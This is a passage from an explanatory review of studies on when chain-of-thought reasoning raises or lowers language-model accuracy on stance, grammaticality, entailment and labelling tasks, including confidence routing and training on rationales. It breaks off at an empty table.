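About half of these tweets have the label "none", so a model that always chose it would score about 51%. Solved examples and debate both scored lower. Niu and Zhang argue that more reasoning can't help when the answer depends on an earlier conversation or on facts about the writer.

Reasoning helped a little when the researchers used it more selectively. Applying CoT only to posts with a complexity score above 0.6 raised macro-F1 from 59.2% to 61.3% across all 2,899 posts. The researchers attribute this gain mainly to a change in how often the model chose each label.

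### Why reasoning lowered stance scores in the Chinese experiments

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, reasoning lowered stance scores at every model size only when the models had been trained on the task. Training made their direct answers more accurate, which left fewer errors for reasoning to correct. All the gains above come from prompting models without that training.

The tasks also differ, in that most of Shi and colleagues' stance items don't ask for a writer's position on a named target, and the model may only need to find the relevant sentence in a passage. Even when an item names a target, the writer may state the stance explicitly, as in the electric-cycle post that began with "Support". Reasoning can help more with posts like the one about Osei, where the writer leaves out a step.

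Language is unlikely to be the main reason, because Qwen 2.5 7B's 4.2-point gain was also on Chinese posts, from Weibo. The prompts may matter more. Shi and colleagues' CoT prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but did not include solved examples, which accompanied the largest gains in English. Cruickshank and Ng's small models gained an average of 0.9 points without examples, which is close to the near-tie on stance for Shi and colleagues' untrained 7B model.

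## Judging whether a sentence is grammatical

A stance can depend on something the writer never said, but whether a sentence is grammatical depends on its form. Researchers often test this with minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one grammatical feature and only one is well formed. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, discuss this pair:

- **A, grammatical:** "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes."
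- **B, ungrammatical:** "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes."

"Ever", like "any", needs a word such as "not" or "only" in the right position. In A, "only" applies to the whole subject, which makes "ever" acceptable. In B, it applies just to Danielle, so "ever" is not acceptable.

### Three ways to get a judgement

**Compare probabilities.** Researchers can score a sentence by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives its *T* tokens:

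**score = (1 / *T*) × sum of log p(token, given the earlier tokens)**

A and B contain the same eight words, so any difference in their scores comes from word order. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model gives "ever" a probability of 0.002 after the opening of A and 0.0002 after the opening of B. If the other tokens contribute equally, A is ten times as probable as B, and the model is marked correct without having to answer a question.

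In the direct-answer method, the prompt shows both sentences and asks which is more grammatically acceptable, and the model outputs A or B. The model has to interpret the question as well as the sentences, so it can assign sentence A a higher probability than sentence B and still answer B.

When Scheinberg and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, to reason before giving a verdict, it chose B. It first paraphrased B as saying that a popsicle freezes only if Danielle and nobody else admires it. This paraphrase moves "only" to a position where it would make "ever" grammatical, which removes B's error. The model then concluded that both sentences were grammatical and picked B as the clearer one.

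Scheinberg and colleagues found that other models also began by paraphrasing or translating, which often hid the grammatical feature being tested. But this failure isn't typical of Sonnet's overall results: on 100 pairs that test words like "ever", it scored 75.7% with direct answers and 79.0% with CoT.

A sentence's probability depends on its subject matter and on how common its wording is, as well as on its grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, so a model may give it a much higher probability than a correct sentence about something unusual. Probabilities are therefore better for comparing the two sentences in a minimal pair than for judging sentences one at a time.

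### Grammatical knowledge in a model's activations

If a model's activations separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, the model may have the relevant knowledge even when it judges a sentence wrongly. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for this knowledge in six base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

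The team took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a probe on the model's activations at the last token to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies. Cox and colleagues had used a similar method for a different task. The model generated no text, and the test sentences were not in the probe's training data.

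The main test was BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs covering 67 grammatical patterns. The correct sentence had the higher probability in 75% to 80% of pairs, depending on the model, and the probe identified it in 80% to 88%. On pairs testing words like "ever", the figures were 67% to 72% for probability and 80% to 91% for the probe.

The difference was larger when the team compared sentences from different pairs. The AUC for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences was about 0.6 for probability and between 0.71 and 0.79 for the probe.

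The probe seems to pick up form more than meaning. It did worse than probability at separating plausible sentences from grammatical but implausible ones, such as "The actor won the battle." Although trained on English, it also worked to some extent in other languages. On Chinese minimal pairs, it was right 63% to 75% of the time, 4 to 13 points better than probability.

Wang and colleagues also showed the models solved examples and asked them whether each test sentence was grammatical. The probe did better than the models' answers for every model on all three English datasets. On BLiMP, the answers from the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 2-billion-parameter Gemma models scored close to chance, while the probe picked the grammatical sentence in over 80% of pairs.

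So even very small models contain a good deal of grammatical information that their direct answers don't reflect. Part of the gap may come from using base models, which often struggle with questions of any kind. A probe shows only that the information is available to a trained classifier, and the model may not use it when it answers. The knowledge is also incomplete. On pairs that test ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out repeated words, the probe did worse than probability for all six models.

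### The model's own reasoning or a supplied rule

CoT might help a model apply a rule it already knows. Scheinberg and colleagues compared CoT with giving the model the rule. A large model, either Sonnet or OpenAI's o1, wrote an explanation of the rule for beginners in about 250 words, without full example sentences. The test model read this explanation before judging each pair, either directly or with CoT.

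The test used minimal pairs in English, Chinese and Russian, mainly keeping the patterns that were hardest for GPT-4o, a large model. Each pair appeared three times, with the sentence order varied so that a bias toward answering "A" would not distort the results. The table shows percent accuracy using o1's explanations.

| | Direct | CoT | Rule, then direct | Rule, then CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
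| Smaller models, English | 66.0 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 84.5 |
| Smaller models, Chinese | 77.4 | 77.1 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| Smaller models, Russian | 84.3 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 91.8 |
| **Smaller models, average** | 75.9 | 77.3 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| **Large models, average** | 88.0 | 90.7 | 95.2 | 96.2 |

The smaller models' averages come from their individual scores. The paper's own summary gives 75.0, 76.2, 84.8 and 90.4, apparently because the first three columns use Llama's average over all three languages instead of its Russian score.

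The smaller models gained 1.4 points from reasoning alone and 9.0 from being given a rule. Once they had the rule, reasoning added another 5.5 points. This suggests that they can often apply a rule step by step but are less reliable at finding the right one.

It's uncertain whether any of the three models is small by the 10-billion-parameter standard. The sizes of GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku are not public. The third model is listed as "Llama 3.3 9B", but the Llama 3.3 that Meta released has 70 billion parameters.

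The models also responded differently to CoT. Haiku improved in all three languages, by 10.8 points in English. GPT-3.5 got worse in all three, by 5.2 points in English. Llama gained over three points in English and Russian but lost 4.5 in Chinese.

One pattern had a large effect on the Chinese results. A Chinese question that offers a choice with *haishi* ("or") can't also contain the question particle *ma*. The smaller models usually chose the sentence with both words, and reasoning made this worse. Llama's accuracy fell from 40.7% to 8.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When given the rule, all three models scored at least 99%.

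The test has only 50 such pairs, but they make up a sixth of the Chinese score and account for about 70% of the gain from the rule. Without them, the rule would have added about 5.5 points in Chinese and CoT about 2.8, so the rule's advantage over CoT would have been much smaller.

In English, GPT-3.5 improved only when it was given the relevant rule by itself, so extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit. It scored 67.9% with direct answers, 72.5% with the relevant rule, 64.1% with an explanation of an unrelated pattern, and 61.3% with a "textbook" of all the English explanations. Having to choose the right rule limits the method's practical use, because someone checking an unfamiliar sentence may not know which one to supply.

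Even a relevant explanation can lower a model's accuracy. On sentence pairs that test which objects a verb can take, GPT-3.5 scored 77.3% when answering directly, 46.7% when given o1's explanation of the rule, and 79.3% when given Sonnet's.

A model can also reason incorrectly after reading a correct rule. Chinese question words normally stay where the answer would go. Asked to pick the grammatical sentence from one pair, GPT-3.5 correctly noted that *shenme* ("what") came before the verb in the ungrammatical sentence. It then wrote that the word came after the verb and chose that sentence. On such pairs, GPT-3.5 scored 98.3% when it answered directly, 83.0% when given the rule, and 88.7% when given the rule and told to reason step by step.

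Scheinberg and colleagues did not ask the smaller models to write the rules, so they couldn't show whether such a model can explain a pattern well enough to help itself. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested models known to be small, and one of their results suggests that it sometimes can. Qwen 2.5 7B gained most from CoT on adjective order. English adjectives follow a well-known sequence, such as size before colour, which a model could recall and apply one word at a time. In Shi and colleagues' Chinese linguistics task, the 7B model gained from CoT before training and lost afterwards, but this result is less informative because the task also covers metaphors.

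### Learning an invented grammar

A model can use the rules of English it has already learned, but it has to infer the rules of an invented grammar from examples. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) borrows a task with an invented grammar from psychology. In some experiments, people who tried to put the rules into words did worse than people who judged by intuition, but in other experiments they did not.

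The team made 100 finite-state grammars. Each works like a map of one-way streets with a letter on each street, and every route through the map spells a valid string. For each grammar, the team showed the models 15 valid strings, then had them judge 44 new ones, one at a time. Half of the new strings were valid, and the rest had one letter changed so that they broke the rules. The team asked the models either to answer only "Yes" or "No", or to reason first. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50%.

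| Model | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 |

Reasoning lowered the scores of seven of the eight models. The two small models lost only about two points each, but their direct answers were already close to guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. The result is therefore strong evidence about GPT-4o but weak evidence about small models.

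Liu and colleagues also report a 36.3-point drop for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They compare its 57.7% with the 94.0% that GPT-4o scored on the same 440 strings when answering directly, so the drop combines the effect of reasoning with other differences between the two models. In a better comparison, which used only GPT-4o, having the model write five explanations and vote for the best one gave 64.6%, hardly better than its 62.5% with ordinary CoT on those strings.

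The proposed explanation is that simple, general rules are easier to put into words than a complicated set of permitted letter sequences. A model that has to state the pattern may replace a good implicit judgement with a poor explicit rule. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) supports this with other tasks in which models learn a pattern from examples. The patterns the models stated were often wrong, but their CoT answers were more accurate than those patterns would predict, so the models still seem to use some implicit judgement.

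Two studies from 2026 tested related ideas without rerunning the original task. *SyntaxBench* includes tasks such as finding the longest string. On this benchmark, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 did worse with thinking switched on when the prompt had one solved example, and unreadable answers did not cause the drop. Thinking sometimes made no difference to the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Both models are too large for these results to settle the question for small ones.

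*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tests whether reasoning weakens learned associations more generally. Reasoning sharply reduced stereotyped word choices in GPT and Claude models but barely changed them in Gemini and Llama. It did not have this effect on associations unrelated to social groups. If reasoning simply suppressed patterns learned from statistics, both kinds of association should have weakened.

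Whether deliberation makes people worse at a task does not reliably predict whether chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning will hurt a model. In the final version of their study, Liu and colleagues tested CoT on six tasks where deliberation makes people worse, and report large losses on three and mixed effects on the other three.

### Following sentences inside sentences

Reasoning has a clearer benefit when the model has to work out who did what. Consider "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed." It is grammatical but hard to follow, because each new clause interrupts the one before it. A reader can take it apart from the inside out:

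1. The boy saw the dog.
2. The dog chased the cat.
3. The cat meowed.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on 9,720 questions about such sentences, which had one to six nested clauses. Half of the sentences described plausible events, and the rest used the same structure for unlikely ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter, so that a model couldn't rely on what usually happens. The hardest questions were about what led to an event or what followed from it.

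Thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the hardest questions about plausible sentences with six nested clauses from 18.0% to 58.8%. For implausible sentences, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 60.8% on the hardest questions and from 43.0% to 91.9% on easy ones, such as who did a given action.

Thinking sometimes lowered accuracy. For implausible sentences with one nested clause, it reduced Claude's accuracy on medium questions, which included counting the people or things in the sentence, from 95.0% to 82.5%. In one example, Claude first reached the correct count of four, then abandoned it after more reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found similarly excessive reasoning in another large model, which often wrote about 1,000 tokens even for simple comparison sentences.

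Madhusudan and colleagues tested only large models, so small models may not gain as much. Their task also differs from judging grammar, because every sentence is well formed and the model only has to track its structure, which it can do by writing down one noun and verb at a time. But a grammatical judgement may depend on the position of a single word, which a paraphrase can easily change.

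## Entailment, commonsense choices and deciding when to reason

Researchers can compare the probabilities of labels much as they compare those of two sentences. They put a question and lettered options in the prompt and read off the probability of each letter, without having the model write anything. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this method, which they call readout, with letting the same models reason first.

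In a readout, the model processes the prompt once and gives each option letter a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

**p(option) = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all options**

A readout is a direct answer that always contains a valid label. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for options A, B and C become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the answer is A. In the reasoning condition, the team turned on the model's thinking mode and asked it to reason step by step instead of telling it to return only a letter.

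Of the three main models, only Qwen3.5 9B, with 9 billion parameters, counts as small. Its published results include overall scores and a few gains on tasks involving rules and calculations. The task-level results below on unstated commonsense and entailment come from the two larger models, Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

The table gives the 9B model's accuracy in percent, with no extra training.

| Test set | Readout | Reasoning |
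|---|---|---|
| Eight human-labelled datasets, including fact-checking, contracts and figurative language | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Eight other sources, including medical exams, logic and social situations | 66.2 | 75.0 |
| A public benchmark of 13 tasks, including entailment and rating summaries | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| New rule-based tasks, written and labelled by larger models | 52.5 | 92.0 |

The 40-point gain in the last row probably overstates the benefit. The larger models wrote a rationale for each label, so the labels may favour models that also reason. The 6.9-point gain on the human-labelled datasets is more reliable evidence, although Chen and colleagues don't break it down by dataset.

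### Where reasoning helped

Reasoning helped the 9B model most on calculations with dates and amounts, where the model gained 37 to 43 points on three sets of tasks. Its direct answers were often off by a day or a few dollars.

It also gained 31 points on a task that chains several rules together. In one case, a delay on the first leg of a journey makes the traveller 90 minutes late at the final destination, which entitles them to a free rebooking. A model that writes down the final delay can check it against the rule. The larger models gained less because they already solved most of these items directly.

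WinoGrande tests commonsense knowledge that the text leaves out. An invented item in its style is "Ravi drank the shake on the bus but left the cereal at home, because the ___ needed a spoon." The answer depends on knowing that people eat cereal and drink shakes, and a model that reasons step by step can write this down before choosing. Reasoning added 11 points to Gemma's score and 22 to the 27B Qwen model's. A majority vote over four of the Qwen model's reasoned answers scored 93.5%, compared with 67.5% for its readout.

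Reasoning also helped in a third way, by eliminating options in multiple-choice questions. It added 10 points on medical exam questions, 9 on LogiQA and 6 on MMLU. These figures appear to be for Gemma.

Small models can make similar gains on logic. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives scores with thinking on and off for a multilingual version of LogiQA. Thinking raised accuracy from 41.1% to 56.0% for the 1.7B model and from 51.4% to 69.0% for the 8B model. The losses that Shi and colleagues found on Chinese logic questions therefore don't apply to small models trained to think.

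### "Seemed tongue-tied"

For Gemma, Chen and colleagues counted the answers that reasoning repaired and the answers it broke:

| Kind of task | Items | Repaired | Broken | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense and pronouns | 500 | 43 | 13 | +6.0 |
| Reading comprehension and paraphrase | 1,204 | 52 | 29 | +1.9 |
| Topic, intent and tone | 2,553 | 70 | 56 | +0.5 |
| Quality ratings | 1,026 | 63 | 79 | −1.6 |
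| Entailment and fact-checking | 954 | 29 | 68 | −4.1 |

The loss on entailment and fact-checking is unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's test gives 39² / 97, or about 15.7, far above the cut-off of 3.84.

Many of the broken answers came from literal readings. In one item, a character "seemed tongue-tied", and the annotators accepted that the character "couldn't speak". The model rejected this after reasoning. An invented chain shows how that could happen:

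| | Output |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | entailment |
| Chain-of-thought | The character only seemed tongue-tied. A person can seem tongue-tied and still be able to speak. Final answer: neutral |

Each step is reasonable, but the answer still doesn't match the label. In another item, someone "had been told" that something was three hours long. The annotators accepted that it was three hours long, but after reasoning the model did not.

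Reasoning lowered accuracy by 8 points on the fiction part of MultiNLI, a large entailment dataset. The model tested was apparently Gemma. On CommitmentBank, reasoning lowered Gemma's score by 7 points and the 27B Qwen model's by 20. CommitmentBank tests whether a model can tell if a speaker is committed to a statement inside a larger sentence. For example, someone who asks "Did Priya know that the shop had closed?" normally takes it for granted that the shop had closed.

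The CommitmentBank test has only 56 items, so the 20-point loss is about 11 items and the 7-point loss about four. With a majority vote over four chains, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 69.6%. Reasoning made 15 correct answers wrong and six wrong answers right. That difference is barely significant under McNemar's test and not significant under the exact version for small counts (p ≈ 0.08). But the new errors had a clear pattern, with the model moving from a definite label to "neutral" or "not determined" in 11 of the 15.

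None of these losses comes from a small model. *Entertain, then Cancel* gives the best evidence that thinking makes small models more literal. It tests everyday inferences from "some" and "or". A listener who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence would still be true if they all did. Thinking lowered the rate of this inference by 28 points in Qwen3 8B and 37 points in Qwen3 4B. For "or", the rate of inferring "not both" fell by 36 points in the 8B model and 62 points in the 4B model.

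The researchers also cut off the 8B model's reasoning at different points and asked for an answer. On 300 sentences with "some", it chose "not all" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% after the full chain. So the chain often led to the everyday reading at first, but later steps reversed it.

Of the 40 open models tested, 30 showed the same shift with "some", "or", or both, and four shifted the opposite way. Thinking improved the 8B model's interpretation of indirect answers, so the shift isn't a general failure to understand implied meaning.

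### An error or a stricter standard?

Most readers would accept that someone who "seemed tongue-tied" also "couldn't speak", so the "entailment" label is correct if entailment means what an ordinary reader would conclude. If it means what must be true, "neutral" is the better answer.

The prompt may have encouraged the stricter reading. In both conditions, Chen and colleagues told the model to choose "using only facts in the context". A model that reasons has more chance to apply that instruction literally, for instance by checking whether the text establishes that the character couldn't speak.

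However, a stricter standard doesn't justify every drop in score. CommitmentBank tests what a speaker takes for granted, so a model that ignores how people use "know" gets the speaker's meaning wrong. The model's distinction between "published by" and "created by", where it also disagreed with the annotators, is more defensible because a publisher need not be the creator.

Lower accuracy on these datasets means more disagreement with annotators. This disagreement is harmful when an application needs ordinary interpretation, such as working out what customers mean in their complaints. The stricter answers could be more useful for checking whether a contract states an obligation, even though the benchmark counts them as errors.

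Researchers could separate the two cases by stating the standard in the prompt. They could ask "Would most readers conclude this?" in one condition and "Must this be true?" in the other, and collect human labels with the same wording. If reasoning lowered accuracy only in the first condition, the model would be applying too strict a standard. If it lowered accuracy in both, the model would be making errors by either standard.

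### Reading comprehension with thinking on and off

A question leaves less room for disagreement over interpretation when the passage states the answer. Belebele is a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages in many languages, and Yang and colleagues used it to test Qwen3 in 80 of those languages. Turning off Qwen3's thinking inserts an empty reasoning block before the answer, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* explains.

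The published scores are averages for each language family. Weighting them by the number of languages in each family gives these overall figures:

| Model | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 54.4% | 64.2% | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.1% | 78.0% | 24% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.9% | 86.0% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.6% | 88.5% | 14% |

Thinking helped the two small models most, both in points and as a share of their errors.

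The gain also depended on the language. Thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy from 64.0% to 76.3% on Turkic languages, but only from 77.0% to 77.7% on a group of Burmese and Chinese in two scripts. The second result is close to the tie that Shi and colleagues found for an untrained 7B model on Chinese reading comprehension, although their task mostly requires copying an answer from the passage.

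Thinking seems to help less with copying or finding something in a text. Yang and colleagues also ran RULER, a test of retrieving information from long texts. Thinking lowered the average score from 85.2% to 83.5% for the 4B model and from 89.1% to 84.4% for the 8B model. They suggest that reasoning adds little to retrieval and may interfere with it.

Large models show a similar split between reading and logic. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), thinking raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy by 3.9 points on logical reasoning questions but by only 0.2 on reading comprehension. The model was already close to a perfect score, so neither gain could have been much larger.

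### Reasoning only when the model is unsure

Since reasoning repairs some answers and breaks others, a system could use it only on items where the direct answer looks doubtful. Chen and colleagues built a confidence router that does this by measuring the gap between the two most probable options:

**margin = log p(top option) − log p(second option)**

A margin of 0 means that the two options are equally probable. At 1.5, the top option is about 4.5 times as probable as the second. The router keeps the direct answer if the margin reaches a threshold, and otherwise asks the model to reason. Here are three invented items with a threshold of 1.5:

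| Item | Top option | Second option | Margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | business, 0.90 | politics, 0.08 | 2.42 | Keep "business" |
| Filing deadline | 14 June, 0.48 | 15 June, 0.40 | 0.18 | Reason |
| "Seemed tongue-tied" | entailment, 0.60 | neutral, 0.35 | 0.54 | Reason |

Reasoning would probably help with the deadline item, but it could change the correct answer to the last item to a wrong one. The margin shows only that the direct answer is uncertain.

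The team set the real threshold at the 30th percentile of the margins on 1,256 validation items. The router combined two versions of each model, using one trained on labelling tasks for direct answers and the original for reasoning.

Across three models and three development sets, the router recovered a median of 92% of reasoning's accuracy advantage over direct answers. It generated 27–58% of the tokens that reasoning on every item would have used. For the 9B model on the eight sources that include medical exams and logic, the results were:

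| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, as a share of full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 71.9% | 0% |
| Reasoning on a random 36% of items | 73.0% | about 36% |
| Router, which also chose 36% | 76.2% | 44% |
| Reasoning on every item | 75.0% | 100% |

The router used more than 36% of the tokens because uncertain items tended to need longer chains of reasoning. It did better than applying reasoning to every item because it kept some correct direct answers that reasoning would have changed to wrong ones.

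These development sets had influenced the method's design. On the human-labelled datasets, which had not influenced it, the 9B router matched full reasoning (76.4% versus 76.3%) with 57% of the tokens. On the new rule-based tasks, the router scored 85.2%, compared with 66.8% for the trained model answering directly and 92.0% for full reasoning. The token counts overstate the savings because the original model has to process the prompt again for each item the router sends to it.

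A router can also lower accuracy when reasoning is less accurate than answering directly. On the 13-task benchmark, the trained 27B model scored 75.7% when answering directly, and the original version scored 72.8% with reasoning. The router scored 74.0%, so using direct answers throughout would have been more accurate and used less compute.

Results from another small model are less encouraging. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested four confidence measures on Qwen3 8B without training it. The seven datasets covered commonsense, knowledge, mathematics, science and longer passages. None of the measures consistently beat choosing at random which items to reason through step by step.

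They also looked for thresholds that would keep accuracy within one point of full reasoning. When they used the gap between the top two probabilities, the model still had to reason about every item. Asking the model whether its own answer was true worked best, avoiding about 9% of the reasoning chains.

Better routing could still help that model a great deal. It scored 57.8% when answering directly and 79.1% when reasoning on every item. An ideal router that used reasoning only when the direct answer was wrong would have scored 83.8% while reasoning on 42% of the items. These figures imply that reasoning on every item corrected about 26% of all answers and changed about 4.7% from right to wrong.

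The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Chen and colleagues trained the model that supplied the confidence scores, and most of their tasks involved choosing labels. Lewis-Lim and colleagues included grade-school maths, where direct answers were so poor that skipping the reasoning almost always lowered accuracy. They also found that the 8B model's confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than two larger models' did. A router for a small model therefore needs testing on the task it will be used for.

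### Training on the answers without the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also tried to build some of the benefit of reasoning into the one-pass model. Rationale distillation trains a small model on a larger model's explanations, but here the small model saw only the final answers. The method has four steps:

1. The 27B Qwen model, acting as teacher, writes new labelling tasks and items.
2. It answers each item four times, reasoning each time.
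3. The team keeps items where at least three answers agree and the majority matches the label the teacher intended when writing the item. This left 10,331 of 16,040 items.
4. The student learns to match the shares of the vote in a single pass.

If one of the four chains ends in A and three end in B, the target is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities *p* are from the target *q*:

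**divergence = sum over options of q × log(q / p)**

A student that assigns probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to A, B and C has a divergence from the teacher of about 0.6. If training moves these to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, the divergence falls to about 0.06. The student never learns to write the teacher's reasoning, so it still answers in one pass.

Adding these items raised the 9B student's accuracy on the human-labelled datasets from 72.8% to 74.9%, compared with a model trained only on ordinary labelled data. However, most of this gain may come from the extra tasks. The team also trained students on the same 10,331 items with different labels:

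| Labels from the 27B teacher | Validation items | New tasks, set A | New tasks, set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares after reasoning | 76.6 | 87.1 | 82.7 |
| Majority answer after reasoning | 77.4 | 87.2 | 83.4 |
| Direct answers | 77.4 | 86.9 | 81.1 |

Reasoned labels gave the 9B student a visible advantage only on set B, where it was about two points. The advantage was more consistent when the 27B model learned from its own reasoned answers, ranging from 1.3 to 2.4 points on the same three sets.

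The 27B student didn't seem to pick up the teacher's literal reading of entailment. Its CommitmentBank score was within one item of that of a model trained without the teacher's answers, while its scores on WinoGrande and irony rose by about three points each.

Training the 9B model on the distilled answers and a wider range of labelled tasks cut the gap between its direct answers and its original reasoning mode from 6.9 points to 1.4 on the human-labelled datasets. On the new rule-based tasks, the gap was still 25 points. Training the model to answer directly therefore gave most of the benefit of reasoning on familiar kinds of language task, but much less of it on tasks where the model had to work through several unfamiliar conditions.

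## Training on labels and explanations together

The 9B student in *Large Decision Models* learned from a larger model's answers but not its reasoning. Shi and colleagues tested whether also training on written explanations helps a small model. They compared five training methods, mainly by having the trained models answer directly, so any benefit had to come from the training.

Hunyuan-Turbo, the teacher, wrote each rationale after seeing the correct label. In a trial of several prompts, this greatly improved the rationales, probably because the teacher only had to explain an answer, not find it. The method depends on accurate labels, though. Given a wrong label for two questions with the same meaning, the teacher wrote that both asked for the same information, but then gave a long argument that some wider context might distinguish them.

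### One item, five training methods

In one dataset, the model decides whether two questions ask for the same information. The paper's example pairs "What's the meaning of lily?" with "What does lily mean?", and the pair is labeled "Matched". The table shows what a model learns to output under each method, though the rationale shown is much shorter than the teacher's.

| Method | Training output |
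|---|---|
| Label-Only | Matched |
| Reason | Both questions ask what "lily" means, and only the wording differs. Therefore, the answer is: Matched |
| Explain | Matched. Both questions ask what "lily" means, and only the wording differs. |
| Mix | Two separate examples, one in the Label-Only format and one in the Reason format, shuffled among those from other items |
| Align | The same two examples, always in the same batch, with a separate loss for each |

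A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each update to its parameters. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the training output, and each update aims to reduce it. For a single token, the loss is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1.

Mix averages the loss over every token in the batch:

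**Mix loss = sum of losses on all tokens / number of all tokens**

Align averages the two kinds of example separately and adds the results:

**Align loss = (sum of losses on label tokens / number of label tokens) + (sum of losses on rationale tokens / number of rationale tokens)**

Suppose a label has 2 tokens and its rationale has 250. The label gets only 0.8% of the weight in the Mix loss, but as much weight as the whole rationale in the Align loss. If the probability of each label token fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the Align loss would rise by 2.2 and the Mix loss by only 0.017. Mix therefore does very little to train the model to get the label right.

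The same arithmetic applies to Reason and Explain, which also average over all tokens. In the Reason format, the label comes after text that usually reveals it, so predicting the label probably teaches the model little about reading the original question.

### Direct answers after each kind of training

The table gives the average direct-answer score over the five test tasks. The Reason scores come from separate experiments that left out the 32B model.

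| Training | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.00 | 42.21 | 62.87 | 78.44 |
| Reason | 25.60 | 50.15 | 64.06 | – |
| Explain | 68.09 | 75.44 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Mix | 70.47 | 77.96 | 86.98 | 90.99 |
| Label-Only | 73.39 | 80.55 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Align | 77.03 | 83.49 | 88.81 | 91.78 |

Align was the only method that beat Label-Only at every model size, and it did so on all five tasks at each size. Rationales can therefore help a model during training, even though the same models were less accurate when they wrote rationales before answering.

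The benefit shrinks as models grow, from 3.6 points at 0.5B to 0.3 at 7B. At 1.8B, the gain is 2.9 points, but it falls to 1.5 without the commonsense task, whose training and test questions may overlap.

The gain at 7B is too small to rely on. The paper reports results for the standard version of Align twice, and the two sets differ by up to 0.8 points on a single task. On stance, the 7B model scores 94.5% in one set and 94.1% in the other, so whether it beats Label-Only's 94.4% depends on which set is used.

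Explain scored 4 to 5 points below Label-Only for the three small models, even though it gives its rationale after the answer, so the rationale can't affect the answer. The lower score must therefore have come from training, and the low weight on labels is a plausible cause. Comparing Mix and Align supports this, because they use the same examples and differ mainly in how they average the loss. Align scored 6.6 points higher than Mix at 0.5B and 1.8 points higher at 7B.

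Training the 7B model to reason first raised its direct score on topics from 66.3% to 90.7%, so it had learned something useful. But its score on commonsense fell from 67.3% to 22.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It probably often failed to give a label alone, which it had not been trained to do. This only partly explains the low scores for Reason, because Reason models did better when they wrote out their reasoning but still scored below Label-Only at every size.

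### Balancing the two losses

Shi and colleagues also varied how much the label counted in Align, using a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

**loss = *w* × label loss + (1 − *w*) × rationale loss**

| Label weight | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Reason) | 25.60 | 50.15 | 64.06 |
| 0.25 | 75.60 | 81.65 | 88.09 |
| 0.5 | 77.17 | 83.67 | 88.72 |
| 0.75 | 76.71 | 83.07 | 88.60 |
| 1 (Label-Only) | 73.39 | 80.55 | 88.51 |

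Equal weights gave the best average at all three sizes and the best score in 12 of the 15 combinations of size and task. Mix, which has a label share under 1%, fits the same pattern, with scores between those for weights of 0 and 0.25.

On average, a weight of 0.75 beat 0.25 at every model size, a weight of 0 was by far the worst, and at 7B even 0.25 fell below Label-Only. A sentence in the paper's appendix says instead that weights of 0 and 0.25 generally did better than 0.75 and 1. This is probably a slip, because the same sentence concludes that labels should stay at the centre of training.

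Rationales did not help on every task. On the stance task, the 7B model's accuracy rose steadily as the label weight increased, from 93.7% at a weight of 0.25 to 94.4% when training on labels alone.

### Tasks left out of training

Training on explanations might also help a model with tasks it wasn't trained on. To test this, Shi and colleagues trained models on all but one task in the collection, then had them answer the remaining task directly. The table shows the scores after Label-Only training and after Align.

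| Task left out | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B | 72B, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
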